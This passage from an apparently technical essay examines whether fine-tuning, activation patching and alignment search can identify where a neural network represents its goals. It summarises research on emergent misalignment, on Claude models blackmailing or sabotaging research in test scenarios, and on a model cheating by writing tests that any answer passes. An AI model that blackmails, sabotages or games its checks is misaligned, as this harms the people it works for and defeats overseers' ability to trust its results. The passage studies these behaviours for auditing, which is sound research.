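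The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, but this reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. Using responses in which the AI also explained its ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3 per cent. Nearly tripling this data, to roughly 85 million tokens (words or pieces of words), reduced it to about 1 per cent.

They then tried conversations in which a user, not the AI, faced a dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Just 3 million tokens of this data produced almost the same improvement on the test. In a broader automated audit, the model trained on advice scored best overall on misaligned behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on cases like the test did not reduce misalignment in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, was also trained on dilemmas like the test and almost never blackmailed anyone, but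 in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than later models trained with the newer methods.

The experiment shows that equal test results can come from networks that differ internally. Both experimental models started from Claude Sonnet 4, so if they behave differently on the same audit, the difference must come from the weights that fine-tuning changed. The audit scores don't show which weights are responsible or whether they represent a goal. Training on advice may have given the model a more general aim, made it better at noticing ethical problems, or taught it a wider range of habits.

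The results also do not prove that reasons alone made the difference, because the advice data differed from the test-like data in format and subject too. The strongest evidence that the quality of the explanations matters comes from a version in which the researchers left out one step, where Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's published principles for its character. The misalignment rate then rose to 19 per cent. But that step may have changed the recommendations as well as the reasons for them.

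In the research-sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI it was playing a name other than Claude. Part of the goal-relevant state therefore depends on the input, and testing the model under one name may reveal little about its behaviour under another.

### What knowledge of training can rule out

The best argument for relying on training outcomes is that developers know the training data, the architecture, and how similar networks turned out, as well as the final score. This knowledge might rule out goals that the score alone does not.

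Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this idea with 298 agents trained to find coloured shapes in mazes. Some agents had one training stage, such as finding red crosses, and others had a second stage with a different object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. They used some of each agent's choices to give every object a score, and these scores correctly predicted the agent's preference in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

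They then tried to predict these preferences from the training history alone. In their model, an object's value is the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its shape. Training on an object raises its value towards a fixed level, and the more noticeable feature gets more of the increase. Suppose the level is 10 and shape gets four fifths of each increase. After training on red crosses, "cross" is worth 8 and "red" is worth 2. If the second stage uses black crosses, their value starts at 8 and rises by only 2, which brings "cross" to 9.6 and "black" to 0.4. The agent now values a red cross at 11.6 and a black cross at 10, although black crosses earned it reward most recently.

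An agent trained only on black crosses would also value them at 10, but it would value a red cross at 8. Both agents would find black crosses equally well, and only someone who knew their training histories could predict that they would choose differently when a red cross was also present.

Brown and Young's full model has 57 adjustable numbers and predicted the preferred object in 87.71 per cent of clear-cut cases, though it had been fitted to the same data. In a harder test, a version fitted only to agents with one training stage predicted the preferences of agents with two stages better than the alternatives they tried. Training history can therefore narrow down the content of a goal. However, the model doesn't identify where the network stores these values. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history,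 so their results don't show how much agents with the same history vary.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 maze agents to measure how their choices vary between training runs. They followed up a result by Langosco and colleagues, whose agent had learned to find a yellow line. When offered a yellow gem and a red line, that agent usually chose the gem, which suggested a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines their starting weights and the mazes they see. When offered a yellow gem and a green line, many of these agents chose the line.

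The explanation lay mostly in how the agents received colours. A screen makes yellow by combining red and green, and the agents received each as a separate grid of numbers. Some had learned to find the line mainly through the red grid and others through the green one. On a plain black background, the agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green line, so someone who knew everything about an agent's training except the seed could have predicted its choice little better than by chance.

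In principle, a developer who also knows the random seed could repeat the training exactly and get the same weights, but she would still have to work out the network's goal. Her knowledge of training is useful only if it lets her predict the goal without examining the finished network, which requires some regularity that holds across training runs.

If two goals predict the same behaviour in training, observing that behaviour does not change the odds between them. Suppose that 99 out of 100 earlier agents went to the right when the developer moved the coin. Before she tests the next agent, she should put the odds at about 99 to 1 that it will go to the right too, however well it did in training. A regularity like this makes the other goal unlikely without ruling it out, so it is weaker than an identifying restriction in Koopmans's sense.

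For a rare but dangerous goal, odds of 99 to 1 may be far too low. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to find a white line and found only one highly capable agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If a share f of training runs produces some unwanted goal, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. Seeing no cases in 512 runs would therefore rule out only rates above about 0.6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs and a test that always detects the unwanted goal when it is present. Each maze agent took about 40 minutes to train on one graphics processor, but repeating the training of a leading language model even a few hundred times would be infeasible.

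## Fine-tuning as an experiment on goals

Fine-tuning a finished model takes far less compute than training one from scratch, so a researcher can make many copies of a model and train each on different data. This gives her models with different weights to compare. An assistant that flatters every user has the same weights in every conversation, so comparing its conversations does not show which part of the weights is responsible, just as more days with z = 0 did not identify the demand curve. If she fine-tunes one copy to flatter and another to be blunt, she can compare two versions of the disposition that started from the same weights.

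### The choice of data as an instrument

Suppose a researcher suspects that one direction in a model's activations controls flattery. Let D be the average strength of the activations along that direction, and let Y be the share of answers that flatter the user. Comparing models that happen to have high and low D would not show whether D affects Y, because something else might raise both. She therefore uses the choice of fine-tuning data as an instrumental variable, tossing a coin for each copy of the model to decide whether to fine-tune it on flattering or neutral answers.

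In an invented example, the neutral copies have D = 0.2 and Y = 0.10 on average, and the flattering copies have D = 0.7 and Y = 0.60. The estimated effect of D on Y is the change in Y divided by the change in D:

(0.60 − 0.10)/(0.7 − 0.2) = 1.0.

If the effect is the same at every level of D, raising D by 0.1 causes flattery in 10 per cent more of the model's answers. This is the same calculation that gave the slope of demand from two days with different weather.

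The coin toss makes the choice of data random, and the shift in D shows that the choice is relevant. Exclusion is harder to defend, and Imbens calls it typically the most controversial assumption behind the method. In one of his examples, the instrument is a letter encouraging randomly chosen doctors to vaccinate their patients against flu, but a doctor who received it might also have taken other precautions. Fine-tuning similarly changes many of a model's habits at once. Flattering examples might also teach the model to avoid criticism or to agree with whatever the user said last, and either habit could raise Y other than through D.

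If the researcher can put an upper limit on this bypass, she can calculate a range for D's effect on Y. Suppose at most 0.20 of the 0.50 increase in Y bypassed D. Then D accounts for between 0.30 and 0.50 of the increase, and its effect is between 0.6 and 1.0. If the bypass could also have lowered Y by up to 0.20, the range is 0.6 to 1.4. The possible error is the size of the bypass divided by the change in D, so even a small bypass can cause a large error when the instrument barely changes D. If the data had raised D by only 0.05 instead of 0.50, a bypass of 0.02 would have caused as much uncertainty as the bypass of 0.20 does.

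Fine-tuning more copies would not narrow this range. If a second data set gave a ratio of 0.3, something must bypass D or the effect of D must differ between models. She could test for a bypass more directly by holding D fixed while changing the data. But even an estimate free of any bypass would show only that D controls flattery in the fine-tuned copies. It would not show what the original model was steering towards or which part of it was responsible.

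### Why changed weights do not mark the old goal

One might hope to find the old goal by training a model to pursue a different one and looking for the weights that changed most. The corridor agent shows why this fails. Take an agent that always goes right, and suppose its goal value sits in the units' biases, b1 and b2, which are constants that the units output whatever the input. Then

P(right) = (1 + b1 + b2)/2.

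The researcher now trains the agent to go left. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change in that weight would affect the objective. P(right) is equally sensitive to both biases, so every step lowers both by the same amount. Training stops when their sum has fallen by 2, to −1, so each bias falls by 1.

| Location of the old goal | Biases before | Biases after | Change |
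|---|---|---|---|
| all in unit 1 | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| all in unit 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| half in each | (1/2, 1/2) | (−1/2, −1/2) | (−1, −1) |

The change is the same wherever the old goal was. In the first row, the old goal value was entirely in unit 1 and the new one is entirely in unit 2. The size of a weight's change reflects how sensitive the behaviour is to that weight, and the behaviour can be highly sensitive to a weight that held none of the old goal. The researcher could read this tiny agent's biases before training, but in a real network she would not know which weights to read.

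### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

The change itself may still reveal what the new data taught the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models with their originals. Researchers had trained 20 of them to believe false facts (such as wrong advice about baking cakes), six to give harmful advice, six to play a game in which they hide a word, and one to love cats.

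Minder and colleagues ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. They recorded the middle layer's activations on the first five tokens and averaged the difference between the two models. To interpret this difference, they translated it into the words it most resembles, which for the cat-loving model included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". They also added a magnified version of it to the activations while the model was writing. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat-loving model then wrote about a cosy cat coffee.

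To measure how much these traces reveal, the researchers gave them to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been fine-tuned on. With the traces and five questions to the models, the agent identified the broad subject for 91 per cent of the models. An agent without the traces managed 39 per cent, even with 50 questions. On details, the agent with the traces earned one of the two highest grades for 30 per cent of the models, compared with 1 per cent for the agent without them.

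This is strong evidence of what someone added, but the traces depend on how they added it. All the examples in a narrow data set share a subject, so a model can predict them better by representing that subject all the time. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by resetting the activations along the difference to their values before fine-tuning. All three models they tested became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the traces were a kind of overfitting.

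Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces. One ordinary example for every ten fine-tuning examples weakened them substantially, and with equal amounts the agent could no longer reliably identify even the subject. Some models, most clearly a small Llama model, also learned the false facts less well, which may explain part of the loss. Broad training of the kind that turns a text predictor into an assistant left few or no traces. This method could therefore miss a goal that a model acquired during such training, and success on models with planted goals may overstate what an audit would find in other models.

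The method also provides little evidence about where in the network training added information. The researchers chose the middle layer because they expected it to have the richest representations, and information added in earlier layers would be readable there too.

### Is there one direction for misalignment?

Fine-tuning on a narrow task sometimes changes a model's behaviour far outside that task. Jan Betley and others found that models fine-tuned on computer code with security flaws began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Edward Turner and others later produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. Each data set is a different way to intervene on the model, so researchers can test whether they all change the same internal variable.

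In 2025 Anna Soligo, Turner and others reported that they do. According to Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, they averaged a model's activations over its misaligned answers and over its aligned ones, and took the difference as the "misalignment direction". Directions from models trained on different data had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.)

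Li and colleagues found that the agreement depends on the format of the data. In one 32-billion-parameter model, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for those from medical advice and insecure code. In a second model, they rewrote the medical advice as code with the same content, and the directions from the two versions had a similarity of only 0.46. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also reports that directions differ by subject and that there is no single "evilness" vector.

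The most telling result comes from an intervention on a model that Li and colleagues had trained on bad medical advice. The model gave misaligned answers 4.48 per cent of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction from its activations reduced this to 1.30 per cent, but removing the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code increased it to 15.28 per cent. If both directions had measured the same goal, removing either should have reduced the rate. When several similar data sets yield the same direction, it may partly reflect what they have in common, such as the format of a request for advice.

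A direction that can produce misalignment need not contain all of the state responsible for it. In the artificial tasks of *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), adding one direction made a model misaligned, but subtracting it from a misaligned model only partly repaired it. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that in small models from four families, each model's own direction had specific effects on its misbehaviour. Directions translated from one model to another still changed behaviour, but the effect no longer depended on using the right direction.

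Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components instead of shared directions. They fine-tuned three copies of one small model on the medical, financial and sports data, and ranked 368 attention heads in each copy by how far the head's new output pushed the original model along the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. When the researchers replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model, misaligned answers became much rarer:

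| Fine-tuning data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads from the same layers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The comparison with random heads makes this fairly specific evidence about location. However, the test used only nine questions, and all the training data were advice, so fine-tuning on insecure code might act through other heads. A head's output can also change because its input from earlier layers has changed. Much of the change passes through the five heads, but fine-tuning may have made it elsewhere.

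### A structure that was there before

Fine-tuning may reveal something about the original model if the data activate a misaligned character that the model could already represent, rather than creating a new one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this idea on a 14-billion-parameter model. Before any fine-tuning, the model processed the same answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as cautious. Since the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. For each of four subject areas, Nadaf summarised these differences with four directions. The sets of directions overlapped about 650 times as much as random sets would.

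Adding these directions to the activations of the original model made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned. Removing them throughout fine-tuning on bad data reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5 per cent. However, the model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice in its training data. Removing the directions may therefore have prevented it from learning from the data at all, so the result doesn't establish that the data cause misalignment entirely through these directions. When Nadaf removed the directions only after fine-tuning, about a third of the misalignment disappeared.

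The results also suggest that someone can know which activations carry a disposition without knowing which weights produce it. When Nadaf blocked weight updates along the same directions but left the activations alone, the model became misaligned about as often, 26.6 per cent of the time against 26.7 per cent without the block. (The two experiments trained different sets of weights, so each has its own comparison.) Editing the directions out of the finished weights did not work either. After one such edit, about 97 per cent of the structure was back inside the space that the edit was meant to clear.

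The untouched model could already represent reckless speakers, as any model that processes fiction or news would need to, but this is different from having a reckless goal. Nadaf's frozen model produced no misaligned answers until fine-tuning or an intervention caused them.

### Changing a behaviour is not locating it

Researchers have often checked a claim about location by editing that place and seeing whether the behaviour changes. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) is the classic warning about this practice, though it concerns facts rather than goals. It studied 652 facts that the language model GPT-J knew, such as which country a university is in, and located them with a method called causal tracing. This method adds noise to the university's name so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original activations a few layers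 at a time. The layers where this does most to bring back the answer are the supposed location of the fact.

Hase and colleagues then edited the weights of one layer at a time to make the model state a falsehood, and found that the edits did not work best where tracing had located the fact. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in how well the edits worked, because some layers are easier to edit for every fact. Adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent. At the layer that editors usually choose, edits were slightly less successful for the facts that tracing had located there. With other editing methods, including fine-tuning, and other kinds of edit, tracing explained at most about a further 3 per cent of the variation.

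In their interpretation, tracing shows where the network carries a piece of information, whereas editing shows where a change would be enough to alter the output. Suppose unit 2 of the corridor agent holds the whole goal, so that the biases are (0, 1). Lowering the bias of unit 1 by 2 gives (−2, 1), which adds up to −1. The agent now always goes left, although unit 1 held none of the goal and unit 2 still holds the old goal value.

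*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) found the same thing in a language model with 1,024 attention heads. Earlier work had used probes to pick out 16 heads that seemed to represent truthfulness, and a simple edit to those heads made the model more truthful. Wang and Veitch confirmed that this edit worked much better at those 16 heads than at random ones, which looks like good evidence that truthfulness is represented there. They then used fine-tuning to search for the best possible edit at each set of heads. The best edit they found at the 16 original heads worked about as well as fine-tuning all the heads, but edits at 16 random heads often worked just as well. They also tried 24 single heads at random, and five of these were enough on their own. The simple edit had worked better at the original heads only because it was a poor edit.

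If fine-tuning one layer gives a model a new goal, this shows that the layer can redirect the model, but not necessarily that the model represents its goals there. Haseeb and Tahir's experiment is less open to this objection because they restored the original outputs rather than searching for any edit that worked. Restoring random heads had little effect, as expected if those heads carried little of the change. However, they traced a change that fine-tuning had just made, rather than a goal the model already had.

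### Choosing where training can write

Fine-tuning can change a goal by updating many different parts of the network, so a researcher may as well choose which part to update. This makes the exclusion restriction easier to defend, because she can block ways the training data might affect behaviour other than through D.

The simplest way is to freeze the original weights and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The smallest adapter computes a single number a·o from the activations o at one place in the network, then adds a vector b, multiplied by that number, to later activations. If the researcher fixes b in advance and trains only a, the data can influence the model's behaviour only through this number, so exclusion holds by design when the number is D. Freezing all but one layer works in the same way but is less restrictive, since a layer can pass on many changes at once.

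However, the new behaviour enters through the number because the researcher put it there, and Wang and Veitch's random heads suggest that many other places would have worked. The number could also represent several things at once. An adapter trained on flattering answers might combine a liking for praise with a reluctance to correct mistakes, and the exclusion restriction would hold for the mixture without revealing what it contains.

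Gradient routing gives similar control when one training run teaches several things. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let the whole network process every example as usual, but use a mask to block weight adjustments outside the region they assigned to that type of example. In a small network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers, they assigned the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the rest. A second network given only the last 16 numbers could reconstruct images of 5 to 9 but not 0 to 4.

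Cloud and colleagues also applied the method to something closer to a goal. They trained an agent in a simulated grid to visit two kinds of square, "diamond" and "ghost", with a separate module for each. Removing the ghost module made the agent head for diamonds, even when only 1 per cent of the training data had labels. One reason may be an effect they call absorption, in which a region that has begun to specialise also learns related material that nobody assigned to it. When they confined what a language model learned from the word "California" to one dimension of its activations, that dimension also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

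Unlabelled examples can still change the rest of the network, and this leakage is a bypass in the instrumental-variables sense. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured it in models that learned English and Spanish, with a small region reserved for Spanish. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, all tiny by current standards. They also tested whether the rest of a network retains knowledge that was meant to be removed. They routed a larger model's knowledge of biology into one region, deleted that region, and retrained the model on biology. It needed 92 million tokens to recover, about as many as models that had never seen the biology articles. A model that learned biology normally and then had that knowledge suppressed by a standard method needed only 13 million.

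*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied routing to larger language models to contain reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers did not intend. An eight-billion-parameter model solved arithmetic puzzles by writing both a solution and the test that checked it, so it could cheat by writing a test that anything would pass. The researchers froze the original model and added two adapters. Each attempt at a puzzle changed both adapters unless a monitor caught the model cheating, in which case the attempt could change only the "forget" adapter.

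With both adapters in place, the trained model cheated in this way on up to 38 per cent of attempts. Removing the forget adapter reduced cheating of all kinds to almost zero, and the model's puzzle-solving rate was still about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When the researchers left out the routing but kept everything else, the model still cheated on about 22 per cent of attempts after they removed the same adapter. So the routing, and not just the extra adapter, determined where the network stored the tendency to cheat.

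### Old goals are harder to place

These designs locate what training adds, because the researcher knows which weights were free to change. A tendency that the model already had could be anywhere in the frozen part. Another experiment by Ward and colleagues shows how the two can interact. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on recordings of coding sessions, half of which contained cheating, and removed the forget adapter. When they then instructed the model to cheat, it never did, whereas the original model cheated on about 30 per cent of tasks. The weights behind the original tendency were all still there, unchanged, so something in the remaining adapter must have been counteracting them. (This was a single training run.)

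Researchers can also try to move old knowledge to a place they choose. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes such a method for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only some of many parallel sub-networks called experts. Dangerous material updates only a few designated experts, while ordinary text updates only the others, which must learn to work without the designated ones. This is meant to make dangerous knowledge already in the other experts decay from lack of use. Where the model stores new knowledge follows largely from the design, but researchers have to measure the decay. Knowledge in the attention layers and other shared parts cannot decay this way because the method freezes those parts.

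In the corridor example, suppose the researcher freezes unit 2 and trains the right-going agent to go left. The bias of unit 1 must then fall by 2, whether the old goal was in unit 1, in unit 2 or split equally between them. She knows exactly where the new tendency is, but deleting it makes the agent go right again in all three cases, so she still can't tell where the old goal was. Setting the whole activation of unit 1 to zero would distinguish the cases. The agent would still go right if unit 2 held the entire goal, would go right three times out of four if each unit held half, and would choose at random if unit 1 held it all. But this intervention on activations would work just as well on the original agent, without fine-tuning.

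## Interventions on a network's activations

A researcher who can run a network on her own computer can overwrite some of its activations partway through a run and observe what it does next. In the corridor, the three coin-seeking agents always make the same choices, but they respond differently when someone changes unit 1's activation. Such interventions therefore give more direct evidence about where a network represents its goals than any record of its choices does. But they rely on assumptions about how the rest of the network responds, and these can fail without any visible sign.

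### Removing a value or replacing it

Ablation removes a component from the computation by replacing its activation with a fixed value, usually zero or its average over many inputs, and then running the later parts of the network as usual. If the behaviour changes, something in the network depended on that component.

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from a different run. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a language model that correctly completes sentences about where landmarks are. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores one component's activation. She then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing the same component's activation with the stored one. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps to retrieve landmarks' locations.

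Suppose the coin is on the right in the corridor, so all six agents go right with probability 1. The researcher can replace unit 1's activation with the one it has when the coin is on the left, or set it to zero. The table shows P(right) after each intervention.

| Content of the goal | Location of the goal | Unit 1 copied from a coin-left run | Unit 1 set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | all in unit 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
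| Coin | all in unit 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin | half in each | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Right | all in unit 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Right | all in unit 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | half in each | 1 | 3/4 |

Copying gives a different result for each coin-seeker, so it identifies where a coin-seeker's goal is. It cannot locate a right-goer's goal, because unit 1 of a right-goer has the same activation wherever the coin is, so copying that activation changes nothing. Setting unit 1 to zero gives a different result for each right-goer, but it gives the same three results for the coin-seekers, so it identifies where the goal is but not what it is. An ordinary run with the coin on the left would show what the goal is, and combining that run with setting unit 1 to zero would leave only one of the six structures.

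The zero is the weak point. If unit 1 holds a right-goer's whole goal, its activation is always 1, and the rest of the network has never received a zero from it. The table assumes that the agent would simply add the zero to the other activation. Suppose instead that unit 2 holds the goal, that unit 1 is a light sensor, and that the agent wanders at random in the dark:

P(right) = (1 + h1·h2)/2.

The corridor has always been lit, so h1 has always been 1. Setting it to zero gives P(right) = 1/2, the same result we would get if unit 1 represented the goal. Replacing h1 with its average would avoid the unfamiliar value, but that average is also 1, so nothing would change.

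An assistant that flatters every user is like an agent that always goes right. It has the same disposition in every conversation, so copying activations from one conversation to another can't reveal that disposition. The activations would have to come from a different model, as when Haseeb and Tahir put the original model's head outputs into its fine-tuned copies.

Patching is better suited to aims that vary with the input. Suppose the assistant receives one request for the cheapest flight and another for the fastest. If copying a component's activation from the second run into the first makes the assistant look for fast flights with no loss of competence, then the difference between the two aims passes through that component. The aim may still be formed elsewhere. Copying the earliest activations at the word "fastest" would also make the assistant look for fast flights, because that amounts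 to editing the request.

### Direct and indirect effects

Moving the coin can affect an agent's choice through unit 1 and by other routes. Let Y(x, m) be the probability that the agent goes right when the coin is at x and unit 1 has activation m, and let m(x) be the activation unit 1 would normally have with the coin at x. Moving the coin from right to left then has three effects:

- total effect: Y(left, m(left)) − Y(right, m(right));
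- indirect effect, through unit 1: Y(right, m(left)) − Y(right, m(right));
- direct effect, by any other route: Y(left, m(right)) − Y(right, m(right)).

Copying unit 1 from the coin-left run measures the indirect effect, since everything else stays as it was. For the coin-seeker with half its goal in each unit, the total effect is −1, and the direct and indirect effects are −1/2 each. (The direct effect is direct only in the sense that it bypasses unit 1. Here it all passes through unit 2.)

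The two effects sum to the total effect because this agent adds its activations. Suppose a different agent has two units that both equal c, and it goes left only if both are −1. Moving the coin to the left still has a total effect of −1. But copying unit 1 alone changes nothing, because unit 2 is still +1, and moving the coin while holding unit 1 fixed also changes nothing, so the two effects are both zero and no longer sum to the total. If the researcher starts from the coin-left run and copies unit 1 from the coin-right run, the agent switches to going right, and unit 1 appears to control the agent's choice completely. Copying unit 1 between the same two runs can therefore have no effect or the full effect, depending on the direction of copying.

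Real networks contain this kind of redundancy. In 2023 McGrath and others described a "hydra effect" in language models, in which later components made up for the removal of a component that seemed important. An ablation that does not change the network's output is therefore weak evidence that the component had no role.

### Searching for a direction

Patching one unit at a time is a poor way to find a goal that several units share. When each of the coin-seeker's two units holds half of the goal, copying either one only makes the agent choose at random. The researcher can describe the same activations with rotated coordinates, s = (h1 + h2)/√2 and d = (h1 − h2)/√2. Here s = c/√2 and d = 0, so s contains the whole goal, and copying s alone sends the agent left every time.

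In a layer with thousands of units, nobody knows in advance which rotation to use. Distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and others introduced, learns one. As Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, it works as follows:

1. The researcher writes down an algorithm that might explain the behaviour, such as "set g to the coin's side, then go to side g".
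2. She picks a layer, rotates its activations and reserves some of the new coordinates for g.
3. She runs the network on two inputs, copies the reserved coordinates from one run into the other, rotates back and lets the network finish.
4. She works out what the algorithm would output if g had changed in the same way.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, to make the network's output match the algorithm's.
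6. On new pairs of inputs, she measures how often the two match. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Even in the corridor, a perfect score may not identify where the goal is represented. Suppose unit 1 holds the coin-seeker's whole goal, so its activations are (1, 0) with the coin on the right and (−1, 0) with the coin on the left. Copying s into the coin-right run while keeping d gives (0, −1), and the agent goes left as predicted. Copying s works equally well for the other two coin-seekers. But in this agent the patch works by activating unit 2, which is zero in every ordinary run. The researcher could discover this by also patching each unit separately, but a large network has far too many directions to try them all.

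### Many explanations with perfect scores

To find out how many explanations can pass such tests, Méloux and colleagues chose a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each, and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. Several algorithms can compute XOR. For example, one checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, while another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

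The search that started with the "where" removed different sets of units and connections and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR without error. The units in each circuit could be read as logic gates, such as AND or OR, in an average of 535.8 ways consistent with their activations. The search that started with the "what" took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that could represent their intermediate steps. It found 159 alignments with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent, including some for each algorithm.

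The 85 circuits are related, because adding a harmless connection to one perfect circuit makes another, but choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one candidate. The alignments are harder to dismiss. Both algorithms passed a test that intervenes on their intermediate steps, so the kind of experiment that was supposed to settle which algorithm the network runs left the question open.

It is unclear how the number of explanations scales. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. But when they trained networks with three units per layer to compute more logic gates at once, the number fell as the gates increased from one to four, then showed no clear change. A network that computes more gates has less spare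 capacity for a second explanation. Language models are far larger and perform many more tasks, so they would have more explanations by the first trend and fewer by the second.

### When the map does the computing

Distributed alignment search normally allows only rotations. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if the researcher may use any reversible map from activations to coordinates, however complicated. They proved that every algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with every network that solves it, on five assumptions:

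- the possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can;
- different inputs produce different activations in every layer;
- every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm;
- the network solves the task.

If no two inputs share the same activations, a sufficiently complicated map can work like a lookup table. It can recover the input from the activations, assign the value that the algorithm would have computed, and supply activations that lead to the required output. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

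This also happens with maps that gradient descent can learn in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". They aligned a simple algorithm for this task with language models from the Pythia family. Their non-linear maps reached 100 per cent accuracy even on untrained models with random weights. Those models cannot do the task, so the problem occurs even where the theorem does not apply.

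Where a network seems to represent a variable can depend on the choice of map. In a small network trained on a task that involves comparing two pairs of inputs, rotations aligned well with the early layers and much less well with the third. The relevant variables therefore seemed to be located early on, but with non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in all three layers.

Restricting the search to rotations is therefore an identifying assumption, namely that the network represents each variable along straight directions in its activations. The experiments give the assumption some support, because the accuracy of rotations roughly followed a Pythia model's own performance during training, while the most complicated map scored almost perfectly throughout. But some known representations are not linear, and Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify the restriction formally. Koopmans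 and Reiersol would have objected to adopting the restriction merely because the search otherwise has no unique answer.

A better test set can expose some of these maps. The map's accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that were absent from its training data. A map that works only on familiar names has probably memorised them. Researchers could check maps for goals in a similar way, by learning a map on one set of tasks and testing it on very different ones.

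### What a network with random weights would show

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had deliberately run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests, to show that this practice can produce false positives. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same problem. They gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a language model with random weights, and a probe trained on its activations identified whether each sentence was positive with better than chance accuracy.

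Random weights scramble a sentence but do not erase it, so a probe can still pick up the words that distinguish good reviews from bad ones. A successful probe is therefore no evidence that training put anything in the network. The remedy is to apply the same method to the same architecture with random weights, and to count only what the trained network adds. For probes, Méloux and colleagues found that this removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller. A claim to have found a goal should pass the same test, because a network with random weights has not been trained to pursue anything.

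They call this a very low bar, and a claim can meet it and still be wrong about location. Once a researcher has fixed the network, the inputs and the patch, a component's indirect effect is a definite number, which she can estimate as precisely as she likes with enough runs. The data therefore identify the effect, but they don't establish that the mechanism is in that component, because other components may be sufficient for the same behaviour, as in the agent that goes left only when both of its units are −1.

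### Pathways the model never uses

A patch can also succeed by a route that plays no part in ordinary runs. Makelov and colleagues built a small example to show how, which Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) work through in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. The network copies its input x to its output using three hidden units:

H1 = x, H2 = 0, H3 = x,

output = 0·H1 + 2·H2 + 1·H3.

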